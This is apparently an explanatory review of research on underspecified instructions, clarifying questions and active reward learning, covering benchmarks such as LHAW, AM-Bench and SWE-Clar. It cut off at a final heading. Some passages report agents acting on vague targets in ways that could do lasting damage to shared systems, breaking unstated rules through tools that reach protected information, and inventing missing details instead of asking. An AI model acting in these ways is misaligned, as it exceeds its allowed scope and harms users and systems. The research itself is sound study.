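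Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found many such conflicts in prompts like those developers write for chatbots. In about 11% of the pairs of requirements they tested, adding one requirement made models meet the other noticeably less often. For example, asking for a code explanation that beginners can follow conflicted with asking for a description of the code's error handling. A developer who lists both requirements has not said which should take priority.

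Liu and colleagues studied 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something the finished work turned out to need. The project itself contained enough information for an agent to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. The agent would have needed the user for the rest.

### Defaults learned in training

When an instruction leaves a choice open, such as how long a summary should be, a language model still has to pick something, and it relies on a default learned in training. Training on ordinary text makes common choices likely, and training on raters' judgements then favours the ones raters liked.

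These defaults matter most when people with different goals would use the same words equally often. The words then give no evidence about which goal a person has, so the model's guess depends entirely on its prior beliefs. If 80% of people who ask for a summary want a single page, a model that always writes a single page satisfies them but disappoints the other 20% every time.

Yang and colleagues measured how well such defaults work. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They gave GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B prompts that each stated 10 of the 20, then used automatic checks to test the outputs for all 20. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

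| Type of unstated requirement | Share that models reliably met anyway |
|---|---|
| Format, such as starting with a summary | 70.7% |
| Taken from real developers' prompts | 65.2% |
| Applies only in some situations, such as a weather warning | 22.9% |

Developers therefore often write down what the model would do anyway and leave out the special cases where it needs help. These special cases are also hard to find by trial and error. If each test example has a probability q of revealing a gap, a developer who wants a 95% chance of finding it has to read

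N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

examples. Suppose a weather warning matters for 20% of trips, and the model forgets it half the time. Then q is 0.1 and N is 29, even if the developer notices every omission.

The defaults are in the model's weights, so they can also change without warning when the model is updated, even if the instruction stays the same. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for this. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

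Models also follow requirements less reliably when a prompt states many of them. GPT-4o and Llama met 98.7% of requirements when each was stated alone, but when prompts stated 19 at once, GPT-4o met only 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. Yang and colleagues therefore searched automatically for the requirements worth stating, which improved results by 3.8% and shortened prompts by over 40%. But a prompt that leaves out what the current model does by default depends more heavily on that model, so they also advise developers to keep testing the requirements they leave out.

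These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are probably out of date. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newest model tested, showed the same pattern. More recent evidence on differences between models comes from tests of agents.

### Deleting parts of long instructions

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from complete instructions for long tasks. A language model first identified the pieces of information in each instruction and labelled them as goal, constraint, input (such as which file to use) or context. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces and ran agents on the incomplete instructions. They called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if results varied, and benign if agents reliably succeeded anyway.

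They also discarded instructions that still made sense after the deletion but described a different task. For example, "Find me all users" is a complete instruction, even if the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34.

This left 285 shortened instructions, which they tested on models including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the models. The last column shows the results when agents could question a simulated user who knew the deleted text.

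| Tasks | Complete instruction | Part deleted | Part deleted, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools (MCP-Atlas) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work (TheAgentCompany) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The size of the losses depends on the mix of outcome-critical, divergent and benign gaps, which the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how much harm a typical omission does. Half of the tool-use instructions had outcome-critical gaps. On those, Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 100% to 14%, and recovered to 70% when it could ask questions. When the gaps were benign, it still solved 90% of the tasks without asking.

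The type of missing information that hurt performance most depended on the task. On software fixes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 64% of tasks when part of the goal was missing and 91% when an input was missing, probably because the code already contains most of the inputs. On the tool-use tasks, it solved about 35% whether the missing information was part of the goal, the constraints or the inputs.

How much a model recovered depended partly on whether it asked questions. On the software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score with complete instructions. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its runs, and its score did not improve. Asking was not enough on the office tasks, where GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of its runs but gained only 6.5 points.

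In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash, making details vague did more harm than deleting them. One original instruction gave an exact colour code for a spreadsheet header, and the vague version asked for "a specific shade of blue". The agent solved 29.6% of the office tasks when the researchers deleted details and 19.2% when they made them vague. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to notice a missing detail, whereas it may guess confidently at a vague one.

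Newer models still show large losses. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. Agents had to ask a simulated client all their questions before writing code.

| Tasks passed | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

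The strongest of the nine models Li and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking questions. They did not test it with complete requirements, so its failures may come from missing information or from the difficulty of the work. Agents also did not always understand what the client told them. Depending on the model, they later gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

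### Missing or only vague

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares missing and ambiguous information more systematically. It includes seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with a goal, context or constraint that is either ambiguous or missing. For example, one task is to count the lines in a file. When the goal is ambiguous, the instruction is to produce a suitable summary of the file. When it is missing, the instruction mentions the file but not what to produce.

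Five models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3) attempted the tasks in four *harnesses*, the programs that manage a model's input and carry out its actions. Three attempts at every combination gave 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and followed all the original rules, including any missing from its version of the instruction.

| Version | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Succeeded |
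|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing goal, which usually stops the work. Agents that weren't given a constraint finished just as often as those with complete instructions, but they nearly always broke the rule. The zero in the last row is partly due to the design of the tasks, which included tools that reached protected information or acted outside the rules. An agent that never saw a rule may have had no reason to avoid those tools. How much breaking a rule it never saw counts against an agent depends on whether a sensible person would have guessed the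 rule.

Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did for all three kinds of gap, which seems to contradict the result with Gemini 3 Flash. One likely reason is that Huang's ambiguous versions kept useful clues, while "a specific shade of blue" gives very little information about the exact colour. Another likely reason is that agents got no reply to their questions, so runs where they stopped to ask usually counted as failures.

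To allow for this, Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if users had answered. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced that run's result with the average result for the same model and harness on the complete version. Success with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, passing the 31.6% for an ambiguous goal. This supports the idea that agents notice missing information more readily than vague wording. Success with a missing constraint rose only to 3.2%, because agents rarely asked about rules they had no sign of.

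Success also depended on the model and the harness, the program in which the model runs. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success with complete instructions but ranked fourth and fifth with incomplete ones. Switching the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the larger DeepSeek model's average success on incomplete instructions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

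### Research reports that answer a different question

Deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports, can miss what the user wanted in ways that are harder to notice. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first looked at how three junior researchers reworded queries after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final query contained information that the first had lacked. The added information was most often the scope of the question (45%), a precise technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%).

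They then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave them to three agents. Two ran on small models trained for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and the third was GPT-5.4 with search tools. A judge scored each report on how well it answered the original question. The table shows results for ResearchQA, one of the three benchmarks. The last three columns describe the agents' responses when all three kinds of information were removed.

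| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, all three removed | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79.1% | 29.4% | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0% | 21.5% | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0% | 33.4% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Agents stated assumptions more often on another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu did so in 51% of its responses. But for three of the four types of shortened question, responses that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that showed no sign of noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents mainly notice the larger gaps, where any guess is likely to be wrong. Stating an assumption still lets the reader see and correct it.

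One question was about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema made no difference, because the answer covered severe cases anyway.

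Citations supported the agents' claims about as often as before, so checking the sources would not show that a report had answered the wrong question. The agents' searches suggest that they relied on learned defaults. Fewer of their search terms came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor anything they had found. Some of this shift is automatic, since a shorter question has fewer words to reuse.

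An agent that shows no sign of noticing a gap may still be able to recognise it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often identify an ambiguous question when asked to, but their ordinary answers rarely show this. The agents in Wen's study were not the strongest available when it appeared in October 2026. Commercial research systems, which do not reveal their searches, may behave differently.

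### Wrong goals and missing facts

When an agent fails after an incomplete instruction, it may have misjudged what the user wanted, or it may have understood the aim but lacked a fact it needed. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether a helper who fully understood the aim would still have failed.

The tranexamic acid report came from a wrong guess about the goal, since anyone who knew the user was asking about tonsillectomies would have written a different report. An agent that summarizes a file when the user wanted a line count also guesses the goal wrong. In AM-Bench, though, the drop in success overstates how often agents guessed wrong, because runs in which the agent stopped to ask also count as failures.

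The exact colour code in LHAW is a missing fact, because a helper who understood the spreadsheet's purpose perfectly would still not know it. LHAW as a whole mixes the two causes. Missing facts probably also cause most of the loss in SWE-Clar. Its tests run the finished program, and an agent that doesn't ask the client may not know how to start the program or what form its output should take. The low scores of 5% and 6% are therefore weak evidence of how well the models understood their clients' aims. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier finding that agents tend to invent such missing details instead of asking for them.

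Liu and colleagues' experiment is the clearest case of instructions that leave out facts, because everything the agent needed was in the project's files and records. GPT-5.6 Sol met all five requirements in 64.1% of tasks with full instructions and in 10.9% with partial ones. Across the eight strongest models, success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. Reports of what had gone wrong helped, but they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to only 29.7% after four submissions. Models did better on software tasks, where running the code can expose a mistake, than on research tasks, where they had to find the requirement by reading.

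In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower kind of wrong guess, about which object the user meant. They gave agents routine jobs, such as deleting an old branch of code, and varied how exactly the instruction named the target. When agents acted on an exact name, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. When the instruction used only a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects, the rate fell to 8.6%.

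Ji and colleagues found that agents acted about as often when a mistake could do lasting damage to a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it could not (65.5%). They used smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and turned off the usual requests for confirmation, so stronger agents in ordinary use may act less often.

*RealSWE* (2026) recommends that users describe the desired behaviour when they ask for a bug fix, and the motivation when they ask for a new feature. The motivation can help an agent infer many details that the user didn't think to mention, but the agent can't work out a file name from it.

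### How close is the parallel with reward learning?

In both reward learning and instruction following, several goals can fit the same input, and something outside the input determines which one the system acts on. For Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, this was partly the random seed, and for a language model it is the defaults from training.

The test for harmless ambiguity also applies to written instructions. An incomplete instruction is harmless if everything the user might plausibly mean calls for the same response. Pu and colleagues' benign gaps roughly meet this test.

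But one more sentence is often enough to complete an instruction, whereas more data of the same kind can't resolve partial identifiability. Most underspecified instructions are therefore closer to the case of the red and blue boxes, where the robot had seen too little.

A language model also starts with far more knowledge than a reward learner usually has. Its training text covers many sales reports and holidays, so its defaults suit many people. Those defaults are much less useful for anything specific to one user or organisation, such as a rule about which files an agent may open, and the request might not mention or hint at that rule.

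Finally, an agent can often ask the user about an instruction and get an answer in words, which isn't possible when it learns only from demonstrations and comparisons collected in advance. Asking helps only if the agent notices that something is missing and the user knows the answer. In Liu's payment task, for example, a question would not have helped because the user didn't know the missing fact either.

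## How robots choose which question to ask

A household robot could ask its owner to compare thousands of pairs of routes, but few owners would answer more than a few dozen questions. In *active reward learning*, the robot chooses its questions so that it learns as much as possible from a few answers. Roboticists developed the main methods before chatbots could ask open-ended questions, so their robots mostly asked people to choose between two trajectories.

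The process is a loop. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function it considers possible. It searches a large set of comparisons for the one that scores highest under some rule, shows the person the two trajectories, and updates every probability when it gets an answer:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance that a person with this reward would give this answer

The robot uses a model of human choice, usually the Boltzmann formula, to estimate how likely a person is to give each answer under each possible reward function. After the person answers, the robot updates the probabilities of those reward functions and uses them to pick the next comparison. Finding the best sequence of questions is too hard to compute in general, so the robot looks only one question ahead.

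### Splitting the possibilities in half

In a guessing game, the best yes-or-no question rules out half of the remaining possibilities whatever the answer. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar idea to rewards. A person's answer rarely rules out a reward, but it lowers the probability of rewards that fit it badly. The volume removed is the total probability lost this way, before the robot rescales the rest to add up to 1. The paper's rule, *volume removal*, picks the question with the largest expected loss. In a driving simulator, this rule found the right reward faster than methods without question selection.

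If P(q) is the robot's overall probability of hearing answer q, the expected volume removed is

1 − Σ P(q)²

With two possible answers, the highest score is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, and a question gets this score whenever the robot thinks both answers are equally likely.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that this rule gives the highest possible score to a pointless question, in which the robot shows the same trajectory twice. The question scores so high because the person can only pick at random, which makes both answers equally likely. The same is true of any number of identical options.

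Bıyık and colleagues point out that volume removal works in practice because the search for the highest-scoring comparison is imperfect and usually stops at a more useful one. But the method still produces many questions that people can hardly answer. In their example, a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Splitting the range in half means asking whether 4.9 metres per second is better than 5.1, and nobody can see the difference.

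### Two kinds of uncertainty

A robot may be unable to predict an answer because it doesn't know what the person wants, or because the person doesn't know which option to pick. Only the former makes a question useful. Bıyık and colleagues therefore score each question by its *information gain*:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It equals −Σ p · log₂ p, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. H(answer | reward) is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward, averaged over the possible rewards. This remainder is the person's own uncertainty in answering. The difference, H(answer) − H(answer | reward), is how much the answer is expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward.

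Suppose the robot has two equally likely theories about its owner. Under one, the short route past the sleeping cat is worth 3 more than the long way round. Under the other, the long way is worth 3 more. With β = 1, the owner will choose the route they prefer about 95% of the time. The robot could ask about these two routes, or about two versions of the short route that look the same.

| Question | Robot's uncertainty about the answer | Owner's own uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal score |
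|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of the short route, answered at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Past the cat or the long way round, answered correctly 95% of the time | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.5 |

Volume removal scores these questions equally, while information gain scores the useful one clearly higher. This needs no separate rule telling the robot to be considerate, because an answer teaches the robot more when the person can give it reliably.

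Robots learned faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four simulated tasks, each tested with 100 randomly chosen rewards. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes when answering questions chosen by information gain, especially early on. But they made only slightly fewer than on random questions, so much of the improvement came from avoiding the hard questions that volume removal tends to produce.

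Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on real people. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated machine that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a Fetch, a real robot with one arm, as it reached around obstacles. In each task, people answered 15 questions from each method in a mixed order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they were also significantly less likely to say that they couldn't tell the options apart.

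After the simulated tasks, participants saw the best behaviour according to each learned reward, and they preferred the behaviour based on the reward learned through information gain. The researchers left the Fetch robot out of this comparison because calculating its best trajectory would have taken too long. Participants had ranked the features by importance before they began, to help them answer consistently, so people with vaguer preferences might find the questions harder.

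Even easy questions can be discouraging. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, point out that choosing questions by information gain favours options that score equally under the robot's current estimate of the reward. As that estimate improves, the person also tends to find these options equally mediocre, so they see no progress even though the robot is learning. Dennler and colleagues instead generate candidates near the best behaviour found so far, then show a few that differ clearly from one another. In their experiments, people taught one robot to hand over objects and another to make expressive gestures, and they preferred this method to the alternatives.

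### When to stop asking

Each question takes up the person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain. The robot stops asking when even the best remaining question scores below zero.

If a question costs 0.3 bits, the robot in the example should ask about the cat, because 0.71 − 0.3 is positive. Suppose the owner picks the long way round. The robot is now 95% sure that the owner wants it to avoid the cat. If it asked again, and the owner were equally likely to slip a second time, the chance of hearing the same answer would be 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. The robot's uncertainty about the answer would then be only 0.45 bits, of which 0.29 is the owner's own uncertainty. A second question would therefore gain about 0.17 bits, less than it costs, so the robot should stop. (If the owner would simply repeat the first answer, right or wrong, asking again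 would gain nothing at all.)

The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses a simpler rule. It asks whenever its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which increases with the number of possible goals. In the cat example, this rule also leads to one question, because the answer reduces the robot's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.29. But the rule doesn't account for how much an answer would help, so a very uncertain robot would interrupt its owner even if it had only useless questions to ask.

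The theory behind looking one question ahead is weaker than it first seemed. The 2019 paper claimed that choosing the most informative question each time comes provably close to the best possible sequence. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper by some of the same researchers, says that information gain has no such guarantee, because the proof needs a stronger condition that information gain does not meet. One answer can make another question more useful. If the owner says that noise matters more than speed, for example, it becomes worth asking which noises are the worst. This also affects the stopping rule, whose proof treats the questions as fixed in advance, so a robot that adapts its questions to the answers may stop too early.

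It is also hard to decide how many bits of information a question must provide to justify taking a person's time. Bıyık and colleagues set this threshold by simulating 100 people and finding the point at which more questions had almost stopped improving the learned reward. They lowered the threshold for questions whose two options differed mainly in one feature, since such questions are probably easier to understand. With 100 new simulated people, the robot stopped asking questions close to the best point. A designer with real users doesn't know their true rewards, so they can't set the threshold this way.

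### Better ways to answer

A comparison forces people to choose even when they have no preference. Bıyık and colleagues also let simulated people answer "About Equal", with δ as the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. With δ = 1, a person who sees two equally good options answers "About Equal" 46% of the time. If one option is better by 3, they answer "About Equal" 10% of the time and pick the worse option only 2% of the time, compared with 5% when they have to choose. For the cat question, allowing "About Equal" raises the information gain from just over 0.7 bits to 0.77.

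The extra option reduced mistakes and sped up learning in the simulations, even when the robot didn't know δ. But it doesn't fully fix volume removal, which in the cat example with δ = 1 still scores the question about two identical-looking routes higher (0.64) than the useful question (0.59). Information gain also learned faster than volume removal in the simulations when both allowed the extra option.

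People can also explain their choices. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, followed each comparison with a question about which feature mattered most. They assume that a person names feature f with probability proportional to

exp(β · weight of f · difference in f between the two options)

In the earlier example of the red and blue boxes, the answer helps to separate three rewards that the choice alone could not.

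| Weight on size | Weight on redness | Chance of picking the large red box | Chance of naming size as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Basu and colleagues tested feature questions on driving styles, using seven features such as speed and distance from other cars. A choice between two trajectories can provide at most 1 bit of information, and naming one of the seven features can add up to about 2.8 bits (log₂ 7). Ten people answered 20 comparisons without feature questions and 20 with them. They then watched cars drive according to the two learned rewards in ten new situations, and 74% of the time they chose the car whose reward was learned with feature questions.

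This is a good result for a small study, but each combined question requires two answers, so the two sets did not take equal effort. The feature questions may also have improved the comparisons. In a pilot study, the β that best fitted people's choices was 5.65 with feature questions and 1.6 without. Basu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because their method selects options that differ in only a few features, which makes them easier to compare. Their approach needs features that people understand, which rules out most of what a neural network learns from raw data.

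### Relying on a model of the person

All these scores depend on the robot's predictions of how people answer. Suppose the robot in the cat example expects its owner to choose correctly 95% of the time, but the owner is distracted and manages only 73%. The robot asks once, assigns 95% probability to the answer and stops, although it will be wrong 27% of the time. With the correct model, it would have calculated that the question gains only 0.16 bits, less than the 0.3 needed to justify asking.

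A more detailed model of the person doesn't always help either. Basu and colleagues let simulated people say "I don't know" when several features mattered about equally. This raised the probability that the robot gave to the true reward from 0.012 to 0.016. But when the robot also considered these answers in choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.003. The researchers suspect that volume removal, which they used to choose questions, works badly with this model. That fits the flaw that Bıyık and colleagues later found, but the test used only one true reward, and nobody repeated it with information gain.

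The robot's starting beliefs can mislead it as well. Bıyık and colleagues recommend collecting demonstrations before asking questions, because a demonstration is equally informative at any time, while questions improve once the robot knows roughly what the person wants. But people who demonstrate a task can't attend to everything. Someone carefully steering a robot arm with a mug of coffee around a laptop may give little thought to how close the arm comes to a person. The robot may then conclude that closeness doesn't matter and have to use its first questions to correct this mistake.

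In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot first sorts the features into three groups. It keeps what it learned about features that the demonstrations covered well, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights close to zero. When it then chooses questions by information gain, it tends to ask about the neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is there. In simulations, this method improved the reward earned by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with starting from the demonstrations alone.

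The robot also said which feature it was unsure about. In a study with 12 people, this explanation and the corrected starting beliefs each led to better rewards, and combining them worked best. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot gets that list wrong. In simulations where only one feature had been neglected, explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. A person who thinks only about the distance to other people gives no information about how to balance it against the distance to the laptop. One participant was likewise unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

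### Answers that change nothing

Even with a perfect model of the person, a robot that chooses questions by information gain can waste them. Suppose it doesn't know whether a broken cup would be a loss of 50 or 500 to its owner. Asking could provide a full bit of information, but if the robot should carry cups carefully in either case, the answer won't change how it acts, so the uncertainty is harmless by Skalse and colleagues' test.

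*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier remedy by Nils Wilde and colleagues. The robot finds two plausible rewards where acting on the wrong one would lead to very bad results, then asks the person to choose between the best trajectory for each. The robot learns good behaviour faster this way than by choosing questions for information gain, but it has to be able to calculate the best trajectory for any reward.

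Ellis and colleagues instead let the designer decide when two rewards count as equivalent, for example when they rank trajectories in the same order. The robot then asks the question it expects to bring the rewards it still considers plausible closest to agreement by that standard. This matters most when the robot learns in one setting and works in another. In one test, it learned about writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum, then judged comments on a philosophy forum. The new method did better than information gain in this test and two others, all with simulated people. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly uses one rule for learning the reward and another for finding a good policy.

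The most direct remedy is to measure how much better the robot can act once it has the answer. This is the *value of information*, an idea that decision theorists developed in the 1960s:

value of information = expected reward of the best action after hearing the answer − expected reward of the best action now

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that information gain ignores the reward at stake and can favour questions unrelated to the task. In the cat example, suppose the right route is worth 3 and the wrong one 0. Without asking, the robot must guess and gets 1.5 on average. After one answer, it picks the right route 95% of the time and gets 2.85 on average. The question is therefore worth 1.35, and the robot should ask it if interrupting the owner would lose less reward than that. If the right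 route were worth 30 and the answers were just as reliable, the information gain would still be 0.71 bits, but the question would be worth 13.5.

Asking the same question again would gain 0.17 bits of information, but that information would have zero value. If the owner repeats the first answer, the robot keeps its plan. If the owner gives the opposite answer, the two answers cancel out and both routes look equally good, so the robot expects no benefit from switching.

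This calculation is also a little limited because it covers only the next question. If the robot asked twice more and followed the majority, it would be right 99.3% of the time and earn about 2.98. Two more questions are therefore worth 0.13 together, even though the next one alone is worth nothing.

The value of information is harder to calculate than information gain. The robot has to know which actions it will choose between and how good each would be under every plausible reward, and the penalty for asking a question has to be on the same scale as the reward. A robot that is learning general preferences for tasks it hasn't been given yet doesn't have the list of actions, so information gain, or a standard of equivalence like that of Ellis and colleagues, may be its best available guide.

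## How language models ask for clarification

A robot that can only ask its owner to choose between two routes may need several questions to learn that the owner wants it to avoid the hall. A robot with a language model could ask, "Is there any reason not to go through the hall?" The owner might reply, "The cat's asleep there, but she'll be up by four." That answer gives the preference, the reason for it and when it stops applying, even if the robot's designers never gave it a feature for cats.

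Information gain is much harder to calculate when questions and answers are free text, with no fixed list of either. The calculation depends on how likely each answer is under each possible goal. For a choice between two routes, the Boltzmann formula gives these probabilities, but no formula gives the probability that an owner will mention the cat. A language model has to estimate these probabilities itself or learn to ask good questions without them.

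### Letting the model interview people

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to interview people about their preferences. They told the model to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, but otherwise let it choose what to ask. They call this *generative active task elicitation* (GATE).

"Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models" reports an experiment with 388 people on three subjects: which online articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some participants open-ended questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and made up examples for others to judge. The remaining participants wrote a description of their preferences or, for articles only, labelled existing examples. After five minutes, GPT-4 used each person's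 responses to predict their judgements of new cases.

People could add reasons even to yes-or-no answers. One participant was asked about stealing bread they could afford but couldn't buy because the shop was closed, and answered no, "bc you are causing damage to the store". The reason helps to predict the person's view of other break-ins, whereas "no" alone would have answered only this case.

GATE beat written descriptions in 7 of 10 comparisons on a measure that rewards learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat them for all three subjects, although the result for stealing bread was not statistically significant. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing. Written descriptions could also be wrong. One person wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

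### Keeping track of uncertainty

GPT-4's interviews kept no explicit record of what GPT-4 was still unsure about. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) adds one in a system called OPEN. GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles, such as whether they discuss science, and ranks them by likely importance. A separate program keeps many possible sets of weights on these features and picks the comparison with the highest information gain. GPT-4 turns that comparison into an ordinary question about two made-up articles, and the program updates the weights after each answer.

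About 40 people used each version of the OPEN system and then chose between 15 pairs of real newspaper articles. Given the same answers, the Bayesian program predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did. The program also learned more from its own questions than from comparisons that GPT-4 picked. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons, but the Bayesian program couldn't use free-text answers. The full OPEN system still did best overall, though it went back to using a fixed list of features.

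Participants' own rankings of the ten features predicted their choices poorly. Handa and colleagues conclude that people find it much harder to say how much each feature matters than to put the features in order, which is another example of the problem of unstated trade-offs. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its weakness at prediction may not apply to current ones, but its age shouldn't affect this finding about people.

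In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the language model itself estimates the probability of each possible goal and proposes some questions. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and how that answer would change the goal probabilities. The system then applies the value-of-information rule from the cat example, and acts at once if no question is expected to help enough to justify asking it. The method only works for questions with a short list of possible answers.

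The tests included guessing an animal, where success was worth 1 point, and diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of the 20 combinations of task and cost. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold, but the researchers had to tune that threshold for each task and cost.

The weak point is the model's probability estimates, which can be inconsistent because the model makes each one separately. Suppose it estimates a 50% chance that a user wants the cheapest flight, and equal chances that the user will answer yes or no to a clarifying question. It also estimates that the chance the user wants the cheapest flight would be 90% after a yes and 30% after a no. Those two figures average 60%, but by Bayes' rule they should average 50%. Such errors can make a question look more or less valuable than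 it is.

### Rewarding a better guess at the goal

A developer can avoid these calculations during a conversation by training a model to ask questions that would have scored well. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model, the clarifier, to work alongside a customer-service agent. After each of the agent's actions, the clarifier either asks the customer a question or stays silent. During training the researchers have a written statement of the customer's true goal, and the reward for a question is

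average log-probability of each token in the goal, after the answer − the same average before the question

If the average log-probability per token rises by 0.15 for a goal stated in 20 tokens, the whole statement becomes about 20 times (e³) more probable. If the model's beliefs were accurate and this reward were not divided by length, its average over many customers would equal the information gain that robots calculate.

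The clarifier gets a reward of 0 if it asks nothing. A question that only adds clutter can make the true goal less probable, which makes the reward negative. The simulated customer gives details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the clarifier could get a high reward just by asking, "Can you tell me more?"

Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier with five different agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated tasks for an online shop and an airline.

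| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 0 |
| Untrained, 8 billion parameters | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| Trained, 1.7 billion parameters | 27.3% | 1.2 |

(The separate results for the five agents average 27.0%, slightly below the reported 27.3%.) Conversations grew only slightly, from 24.6 steps to 24.9. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, although the clarifier had trained only on shop tasks. There were just 50 airline tasks, so the gain on them amounts to fewer than three extra successes per agent.

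With one agent, the clarifier raised success from 15.4% to 17.8%, while giving the agent the full instruction at the start raised it to 18.0%. The questions recovered nearly all the benefit of the missing information, but most failures had other causes. When the researchers allowed more questions, success first rose and then levelled off or fell. A robot should limit its questions because answering them takes its owner's time, and a language model should also do so because each exchange adds text that can distract it.

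### Learning when to ask

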